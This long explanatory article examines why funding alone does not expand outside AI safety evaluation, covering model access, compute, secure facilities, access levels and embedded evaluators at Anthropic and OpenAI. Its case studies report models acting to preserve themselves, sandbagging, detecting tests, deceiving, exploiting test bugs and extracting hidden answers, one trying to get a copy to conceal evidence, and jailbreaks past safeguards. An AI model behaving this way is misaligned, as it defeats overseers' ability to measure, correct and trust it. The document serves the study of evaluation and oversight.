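# Why funding alone does not widen the pool of AI safety evaluators: model access, compute and hazardous material

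## What outside testers need, and what a grant can buy

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside evaluators (also called third-party evaluators) run them on models they did not build. Many plans for governing AI depend on the results. Under an "if-then commitment", for instance, a developer promises to pause training or tighten its security if a model passes a stated level of capability, so somebody has to measure the model's capability correctly.

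The main argument for using outside testers is that developers benefit when tests find little danger. Philanthropists and investors put a good deal of money behind outside testers between 2024 and 2026, but the pool of organisations that can carry out meaningful dangerous-capability evaluations of the strongest models is still small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen organisations worldwide in the whole field of AI evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and many of those do other kinds of testing.

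### From a threat to a judgement

An evaluation starts from a specific account of who might do harm, how, and what stops them now. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of a language model that might help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen.

The evaluators then need a task that stands in for the threat. It should test a step where the novice would otherwise get stuck, since a model that helps only with the easy parts adds little danger. In a 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, asked applicants to choose tasks that are bottlenecks in a threat and resemble professional work, preferably tasks that take world-class experts days. Existing tests often don't meet these criteria. LAB-Bench, a set of biology problems, covers designing laboratory protocols and reading figures, but it does not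 directly test whether a model could help someone through a whole project.

An evaluation result applies to the version of the model that the evaluators ran. A developer saves checkpoints (copies of the model from various points in its training), trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and often adds a safety classifier, a separate filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. When a request is refused, the tester learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's knowledge. To find out what the model knows, the tester wants a helpful-only model, one without the refusal training. If the model is kept on the developer's servers, only the developer can supply that version.

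Next the testers try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, give the model tools and software for working through many steps (scaffolding), or train it further on examples (fine-tuning). The gains are hard to predict. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*, which Open Philanthropy cites, found that fine-tuning raised GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points, while better scaffolding made no statistically significant difference. But when the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview, changing the scaffolding improved the results a lot. Models can also underperform selectively, which researchers call sandbagging. So a low score after two days of elicitation is weak evidence of low ability.

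A raw percentage means little until the evaluators know how experts and novices do on the same tasks with the same tools. The next step is to judge whether the scores indicate a danger. Luca Righetti, whose critique Open Philanthropy cites, argues that a model's failure on current tests gives good reason to think it safe, but that success does not establish that it is dangerous. Failure is reassuring only if the testers tried thoroughly to bring out the model's abilities. The developer then decides whether to make the model decline certain tasks, disclose the finding, postpone the release, or carry on.

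### Who does the testing

Thurnherr and colleagues sort the ways of producing an evaluation by who does the work: a government institute alone, an institute with contracted experts, an independent organisation on a grant, or the AI company itself. An institute can use classified material and does not depend on developers' fees, but it spends heavily and does little to help other evaluators grow. A company has the expertise and the model, but also a conflict of interest. Grants leave independent organisations free to try experimental methods, but with less quality control. Their memo covers designing tests rather than running them, though the two are harder to separate when a method needs tuning to one particular model.

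In practice developers and governments rely on a few established evaluators.

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes founded after working at OpenAI and DeepMind, measures how far models can carry out long tasks without human help.
- Apollo Research, under its chief executive Marius Hobbhahn, looks for deception and scheming by models.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.
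- Irregular, a security company, tests what they can do in cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models itself and publishes Inspect, free software on which other evaluators build their tests.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation took over from the US AI Safety Institute, which had tested OpenAI's o1 before release, as had its British counterpart.

Some outside testers are commercial firms. The US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI, a data company, as its first independent evaluator, according to the company's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Under the arrangement, developers could choose whether to take the test and whether to share the result with the government. Accounting and consulting firms such as Accenture have entered the field more recently.

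### The money

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy offered grants of roughly $0.2 million to $5 million over six months to two years, and invited applications from people who wanted to found new organisations. It wrote that outside evaluators "already face significant access constraints", and it expected developers' tighter security to make access harder still. It therefore also offered money for research on access, for example on what an auditor must know about a model's training, but it could not give grantees access to developers' models itself.

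Larger sums went to the established evaluators. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders housed at TED, committed about $38 million to a joint venture of METR and the research institute RAND (RAND, 2024). About $17 million of that was for work at METR (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that it could make excellent use of about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work in 2026, or about $15 million in all.

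CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the commitments METR announced in August 2026 came to around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The new commitments are nearly five times what METR had said its main work could use in a year. They are not directly comparable with the 2024 total, because commitments may pay out over several years, and METR's share of the Audacious money alone was larger than everything it recorded for 2024.

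CNBC reported that the for-profit evaluator Vals AI announced a $40 million funding round in the same month and had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Vals AI builds benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for particular industries, so its growth does not necessarily add anyone who can test whether AI models help with weapons.

Small grants can achieve a lot when the model is already on sale. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes grants of $500,000 for the research group FAR.AI and $200,000 for a six-month task force at Apart Research, both to test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage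 points.

### Four things besides money

Model access means permission to run the relevant version of a model for long enough, and with few enough restrictions, to learn something. It ranges from seeing only a model's outputs to seeing and changing its internals. Before OpenAI released its Astra model in 2026, SecureBio agreed to five business days of testing and received four, NPR reported, although a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its assessment to fit. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes other testers' windows shrinking from weeks to days.

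Evaluators mostly need compute for inference, which means running a trained model. Anyone with a credit card can buy it for a public model, but only the developer can sell it for an unreleased one. If the developer sets a rate limit, which caps how much a user may run in a given time, the limit applies no matter how much the tester could pay. Axios found researchers who shared a single rate-limited connection with other testers and hit the cap before they could finish a large evaluation. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR gets free computing credits, but no money, from the major AI companies in exchange for helping to test their models.

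Secure facilities are the rooms, machines and procedures that isolate a model under test from real networks and keep outsiders away from the model, the test questions and the results. Attackers also target evaluators. In a post on its own security, METR (2026) disclosed two notable incidents from earlier that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would have been much worse, and developers have to weigh that risk when deciding whom to let in.

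Vetted handling of hazardous material means having the permission and trained staff to work with knowledge that could help someone cause severe harm if it spread. Some of this knowledge is classified. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that large-scale work on classified material is difficult in the private sector and impossible for the most sensitive categories. They also warn against overstating this obstacle, since much biological testing concerns practical guidance and troubleshooting and requires no clearance.

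A grant can buy some hazardous material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that to make a harder version of one popular cyber benchmark he would have to buy zero-days, which are software flaws that nobody has yet published or fixed. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, which a single Open Philanthropy grant could cover, but the buyer would then have to keep them from leaking.

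### If the scarcest input sets the output

A simple model makes the argument about money easier to check. It is an illustration made for this purpose and comes from none of the works named here. Suppose that the five inputs are complements, so that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Measure each by the number of full evaluations a year that it could support if the others were unlimited. Then

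$$\text{output} = \min(\text{money}, \text{access}, \text{compute}, \text{facilities}, \text{clearance}).$$

"Clearance" is shorthand for vetted handling of hazardous material, and "money" covers salaries and overheads. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Money | Access | Compute | Facilities | Clearance | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An evaluator today | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
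| A funder triples its money | 18 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| A developer allows two more tests instead | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| A new organisation with a large grant | 18 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| An evaluator with good access and little money | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the second row, tripling the money does not raise output because access is the scarcest input. If a developer allows two more tests, output rises by only one evaluation, because clearance then becomes the limit. In the last row, money is the limit, and a grant would raise output from one evaluation to three.

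The model is too strict in one obvious way: money buys some of the other inputs. A grant can pay for compute on public models, for a locked room, and for the security staff to watch over it. If every input except access is for sale, and a full evaluation costs $c$ altogether, an evaluator with a budget of $B$ and permission for $A$ tests produces

$$\text{output} = \min(A, B/c).$$

An evaluator with permission to run two tests at $1 million each can use only $2 million of a grant. For a model that anyone can use, $A$ has no limit, so the budget alone limits how many tests the evaluator can run. The same grant may therefore do a great deal for tests of released models and almost nothing for tests of unreleased ones.

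A shortage of inputs can also be partial. SecureBio produced a smaller evaluation in its four days, whereas the formula would count either a full one or none. An evaluator with more money can get more out of a short window by preparing its tests in advance and putting more people on them. But qualified people are also scarce. METR's chief executive has said that the organisation struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the AI companies during their careers, which further narrows the choice for an evaluator that wants independent staff.

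### The case that the problem is mainly money

However, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in October 2026 that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He asked who pays these organisations to do their work, and said the field needs a viable business model.

There is a good deal of evidence to support him. Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call for proposals paid for benchmarks that the British and American institutes later used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. RAND and METR promised to share the tools from their joint project to make it easier for newer organisations to enter the field. Evaluators without their own income also have to find it somewhere. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws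 on AI auditors, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. Anthropic, which is paying directly for the Accenture staff it will place inside the company, concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and would prefer pooled or government money in the long run. An evaluator with a secure income could buy its own compute, insist on a longer test, and publish an unwelcome report without fear of losing fees.

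Whether holding out would work depends on how much a refusal harms the developer, and at present it does little harm. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He attributes the short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and that only a legal mandate for outside testing would change that.

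METR is a useful test of the disagreement because it has already solved much of the fee problem. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. Yet it has disclosed that working with nonpublic models and using companies' products for free give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Philanthropy can replace a developer's fee, but it can't replace access to the developer's model.

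Venkatasubramanian does not claim otherwise. He told CNBC that true third-party evaluation needs independence "financially and otherwise", and that an auditor must also ask whether it will lose its business after an unfavourable report. His point concerns the source of the money at least as much as the amount, and it is strongest where $A$ in the formula is already large.

### Three questions for each case

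Whether a grant widens the pool of evaluators depends on whether money can buy what outside testers lack, who provides it, and whether an organisation that has had it once can get it more easily the next time.

The remedy for a lack of access depends on who controls it. A cloud company sells compute to anyone, a government decides on clearances, and a developer decides who sees its unreleased models. Where a developer is reluctant to share access, Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could accredit evaluators, broker introductions, or require companies to share access with particular organisations. A philanthropist cannot do any of these.

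Past access may help a tester get more access, which would put newcomers at a disadvantage. METR has worked on pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. By the time of its *June 2026 progress report*, it had used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR then spent 11 weeks on a study that drew on Anthropic's confidential research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind one of the main estimates, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's earlier access may have led to its later access, but it could also be that METR is good at the work and developers noticed. If the first explanation is right, a new organisation with a $5 million grant starts well behind METR however able its staff are, and further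 grants won't close the gap until a developer lets it run a first test.

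## Testing an unreleased model in days: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5

In September 2025 Anthropic gave an unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to two established evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The institute received it on 22 September, and the finished model was released a week later. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, reproduces both evaluators' findings and acknowledges that they wrote them up "on fairly short notice". According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the two evaluators had less than a week.

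Both mostly studied how the model tends to behave when it could deceive someone or protect itself. The institute ran it through invented scenarios in which it learns that another model will replace it, and an automated judge counted how often it acted to preserve itself. Sonnet 4.5 did so about half as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and less than a third as often as Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model. But it also mentioned that it might be in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

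The institute called these findings preliminary and vouched only for the comparison between models. It warned that the absolute numbers do not show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use. It had taken only initial steps to check the results by changing features of the scenarios. It had also built its tests on a tool that Anthropic shared before publishing it and a scenario that Anthropic's researchers had designed. Borrowing the developer's tools makes sense when time is short, but an outside test that does so may miss the same problems the developer's own tests miss.

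In Apollo's tests Sonnet 4.5 never used strategic deception, while comparison models did so up to 12% of the time, depending on the task. Apollo also found that the model did worse on purpose when hints in the text suggested that a high score would lead its developers to train the ability away. Its reasoning referred unambiguously to being in a test 58% of the time, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and in at least some cases it was more honest when it recognized the test. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the low deception rate came partly from this awareness.

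A deception rate of 0% could come from an honest model or from one that recognises tests, and Apollo's results could not distinguish the two. Anthropic's researchers could go further because they had access to the model's internals. They found that its internal representations of test scenarios as artificial grew stronger over training, and they set out to learn how it would behave with that awareness suppressed. When Charnock and colleagues surveyed the field a few months later, they found no outside evaluator that had used this kind of access to a closed model.

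### Three weeks with GPT-5

OpenAI gave METR longer to test GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that METR worked over three weeks and received all the key background information it had asked for. In some assessments, METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

METR assessed whether GPT-5 could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, could mislead people about its abilities or sabotage further AI development, or could survive and copy itself outside human control. It tentatively judged all of these unlikely, and expected the same of a slightly stronger successor.

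Part of the case was that GPT-5's measured abilities were too low. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a range from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for OpenAI's earlier model o3. METR also checked whether GPT-5 was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of this. But when METR's staff read traces, they saw the model reason about being in a test and sometimes change its approach accordingly. In one run it correctly named METR's task.

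The rest of the case came from OpenAI, which told METR that it had put no direct pressure on the model during training to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the scores and no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR calls this an "assurance checklist" and writes that the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

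An attestation like this gives an evaluator some of the benefit of the developer's internal results without showing them. It requires very little of the developer and reveals few secrets, which is probably why METR could get one. But METR had to trust OpenAI's statement, and "no known evidence" is only as reliable as OpenAI's search for evidence. METR still thought the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had reached in earlier pre-release evaluations. It relied on the same mixture of reasoning traces and assertions for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

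METR acknowledged that it had used no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a capable enough model could have faked the results, although METR thought this was well beyond current models. It also noted that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a company can misuse a model internally, or thieves can steal its weights, before any release. In July 2026, Axios reported the view of Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn that a misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". Some evaluators now want outside testing during training. A longer testing window just before release would not address these earlier risks.

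Other tests of GPT-5 show how much a tester's findings depend on which version they get. Apollo ran 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples and found that the release version acted deceptively in about 4% of runs, compared with 28% for the helpful-only version. Apollo designed the scenarios to provoke deception, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

Information about the safeguards also helped. The research group FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface. It found no jailbreak (a way of prompting a model past its safeguards) that evaded every layer of safeguards and still produced good answers. The UK AI Security Institute collaborated with OpenAI for longer and could study prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. It found a jailbreak that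 evaded every layer, and OpenAI began to patch it. The two efforts differed in other ways, so information may not fully explain the different results, but OpenAI says the extra information made the institute's stress tests more rigorous.

### What each level of access allows

Developers tend to bundle together access to the model, information about it, and time. Charnock and colleagues separate these three, then combine them into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table lists what each level adds to the one before.

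| Level | What the evaluator gets | Tests it makes possible | New risk to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Outputs and raw reasoning, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, classifiers switched off on request; the system prompt and brief assertions about internal tests; at least 20 business days | Telling a refusal from real ignorance; estimating what the model can do without safeguards | Someone leaks or misuses an unrestricted model |
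| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, sampling controls, classifier responses; a detailed description of internal test methods; at least 20 business days | Drawing out hidden abilities by further training; firmer estimates from fewer samples | An evaluator works out the model's size or architecture; attackers obtain fine-tuning data or bypass methods |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves; full internal reports and details of the training data; more than 20 business days | Searching the internals for signs of lying or sandbagging; tampering with the model to expose what it hides | Someone reconstructs parts of the model, in the worst case its weights; competitors copy the training recipe |

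AL1 is black-box access, but it gives testers much more than a public user gets. Its main weakness is that testers can only prompt the model and cannot try every possible prompt, so the results depend on how clever their prompts are.

At AL2 the evaluator can see log-probabilities, the scores from which the model chooses each next word or word fragment. A worked case shows why they help (the numbers are invented). Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. The chance of seeing that answer at least once in $n$ attempts is

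$$1-(1-0.001)^n,$$

which reaches 95% only when $n$ is about 3,000. If the answer is short, a tester who can read the log-probabilities can calculate its likelihood from a handful of queries. That is a big saving for a team working under a rate limit. The developer's worry is that the same numbers can reveal how the model is built.

At AL3 the evaluator can read and change activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust it). Anthropic's researchers needed similar access to study how much Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour.

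In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues (2025) tried to recover harmful knowledge from models that had been through "unlearning", which is training meant to remove it. Five of their attacks used only inputs, as a black-box tester would, and six tampered with the model's activations or weights. The success of the tampering attacks predicted how well input attacks outside the original set would work, and the predictions erred on the side of caution. Fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, even where an evaluator limited to prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

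The experiment has a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. Unlearned models are a special case because somebody has deliberately tried to suppress what they know, and tampering cannot recover knowledge that a model never had. Che and colleagues also worked on models whose weights they could modify freely. Nobody outside the developers has yet shown the same gap on a closed frontier model, because nobody outside has had the access. But the result shows that a failed black-box attack gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

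Both 2025 tests were too short to reach AL1, which requires 20 business days. Apollo and the institute had about a week with Sonnet 4.5, and METR had three weeks, or 15 business days, with GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues took the 20-day figure from the EU's code of practice, under which that is long enough for most evaluations. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they find the obvious problems. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples a tester needs. Richer information about the model can also help evaluators make sense of their results faster, although in a very short window they are unlikely to have time to use all of it.

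They think AL2 is "clearly within reach" of the developers today. They concede that they built the levels from public information, so private arrangements may go deeper than they know.

### Why developers keep the list short

Every tester with access to a pre-release model could leak information about it. In *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, lists what might leak: product features and release dates, the model's abilities, and examples of it misbehaving. Charnock and colleagues add that someone could steal the model's secrets, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators might carry know-how from one company to the next.

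They reply that developers can control most of this by keeping the model on their own servers. Testers can work through an interface without holding the weights, and the developer can issue expiring accounts, give each person only the information the job requires, and log what everyone does. For the most sensitive documents, a company could set up an on-site reading room. Banks and drug makers already open their records to outside inspectors on similar terms.

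Staff time is a harder problem. Anthropic said that its early work with METR required "significant science and engineering support". AI Lab Watch accepted that deep access might be hard to engineer, but could not see why sharing an interface to a model without its filters would be. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms would reduce negotiation and that one member of staff could act as liaison. But they admit that the safeguards that reduce the risk of leaks also take staff time, and the few people who know how to build them may be busy.

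Release schedules are an even harder problem. A month of testing can delay a launch, and if the developer keeps training the model in the meantime, the evaluators may have tested a different version from the one released. Testing late reduces this risk. Anthropic said it found no significant differences between the Sonnet 4.5 versions it had shared and the final one.

Developers may also doubt that outsiders add much. A commenter under the AI Lab Watch post recalled an employee of one company saying that external evaluators are very slow and that its own staff are far better at drawing out a model's abilities. That is second-hand, but it fits the formal position of the developers' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which describes outside assessments as a complement to internal ones, for use "where appropriate". OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments on its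 open-weight model gpt-oss rather than repeat them, because few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat them. It changed parts of the process after their comments.

Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh the downsides, because companies often invite outside assessments when no law requires them to. This inference is weak. A company's choice to offer a week of black-box access shows that it finds that week worthwhile, but is little evidence that it would gain from giving evaluators a month with the model's internals. The replies to concerns about leaks are convincing, but wider access does take time from the developer's schedule, and so far the developer has decided for itself how much time to give up.

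### How an evaluator gets in

Developers give access voluntarily, so they choose who tests their models. Many people get to do brief testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI drew on more than 400 external testers and experts, who together worked over 5,000 hours, or about 12 hours each. People on one public platform made 28,367 attempts to get bioweapons information out of the model. AI Lab Watch distinguishes this kind of red-teaming, in which an expert improvises for about ten hours, from an evaluation by a team that may have spent 10,000 hours building its tests. Far fewer organisations get to run such evaluations before a release.

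METR's early access to models did not guarantee it further access. It tested GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no further report done in partnership with a company until August 2024, after which the reports came every few months. METR has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement. A newcomer could do the same to demonstrate its ability, but it would still need an invitation to test unreleased models.

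Evaluators invited to test a model work under a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements, which require evaluators to submit their work for review and written approval before they publish it. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything the evaluator created with them, and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. By default it gives evaluators models that are meant for release, and it requires strict security when a test calls for a helpful-only version or non-public information. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write that access generally comes through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication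 of an assessment.

These terms support Lawrence Chan's complaint that evaluators have to stay on a company's good side. An evaluator that annoys a developer can lose access to the next model, and it has no one to appeal to. It is less clear whether this pressure changes what evaluators write. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But METR also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. There is no public case yet of an evaluator wanting to report that a model is too dangerous to release, which would be a harder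 test.

A common standard could make it easier for individual evaluators to ask for access, because a tester who makes the same requests as everyone else looks less difficult. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics it is testing. Where relevant, it should also get the system prompt, information about the training process and data, existing internal results and known vulnerabilities. The forum also recommends fine-tuning access when the developer's customers can fine-tune the model.

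Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access. It also judges whether access is sufficient by what the evaluator sets out to assess, so an evaluator with little access can comply by assessing less. SecureBio similarly narrowed its work on OpenAI's Astra in 2026 to fit four days.

### Better access, worse measurement

By mid-2026, METR's access to OpenAI's models was better, at least on paper, than it had been for GPT-5. For its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, instructions for setting up OpenAI's own coding software, and updated answers to its risk questionnaire.

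GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and used strategies that the tasks prohibited. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) if these attempts counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

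The evaluator relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Although the evaluator had deeper access than before, it relied more heavily on OpenAI's own numbers.

METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had told METR about them. In some, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

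### What the money did

Money had little to do with who tested these models. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or model credits, and says payment does not depend on the results. But OpenAI gave METR the reasoning traces and attestations, which METR could not have bought elsewhere.

Grants can pay for the work done before the testing window opens. Apollo could hardly have run 26 evaluations on GPT-5 if it had started from scratch. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund, starting with money channelled through the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund would make an evaluator's income less dependent on any single company, but each developer would still decide who got access to its next model and for how long.

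The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol supports the case for funding better than the 2025 tests do. METR had access to the model but lacked tasks that were long enough, and hard enough to cheat on, to measure it. Money can pay for new tasks if METR can find people able to write them. But METR also wants to know whether training is teaching models to evade monitoring. It says no traditional pre-release evaluation can settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. In 2026, some evaluators began to get that access by placing staff inside the companies.

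## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer, usually in its offices and on its machines, with some of an employee's access. METR piloted this in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The pilot revealed several previously unknown weaknesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

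That summer, OpenAI let in two people from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total after OpenAI invited them back twice. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators also had far more material than three people could read in the time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which often got it wrong.

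Three people working for six days provide at most 18 working days of effort, and the March pilot came to about 15. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a much larger effort.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan and committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, a much weaker promise than Altman's.

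Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much also depends on whether a company's monitors cover every place where a model is working, and on what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model learns nothing about either.

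Charnock and colleagues add a point about security. A developer may refuse to send training records or monitoring logs to an outside office, but let someone read them on a company laptop in a company room. So embedding can open up material that remote testing never reaches, with less risk that it leaks. The cost is that people on site also see and overhear things unrelated to their task. The paper suggests supervising visitors, seating them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take out, vetting them, and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts. (A cooling-off period restricts what someone may work on for a time after seeing a company's secrets.)

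The pledges left the terms open. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind the AEF-1 standard, tried to fix a minimum. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They asked for five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the developers, keep editorial control, have no other significant business with them, and take no payment that depends on the findings.
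2. A developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be able to describe their methods, findings and access, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
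4. The company should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, in court or by cutting off money.
5. Evaluators should get the access of the company's own highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Four days later OpenAI published its own list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list named four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the findings are published.

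### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. Anthropic also wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

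On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

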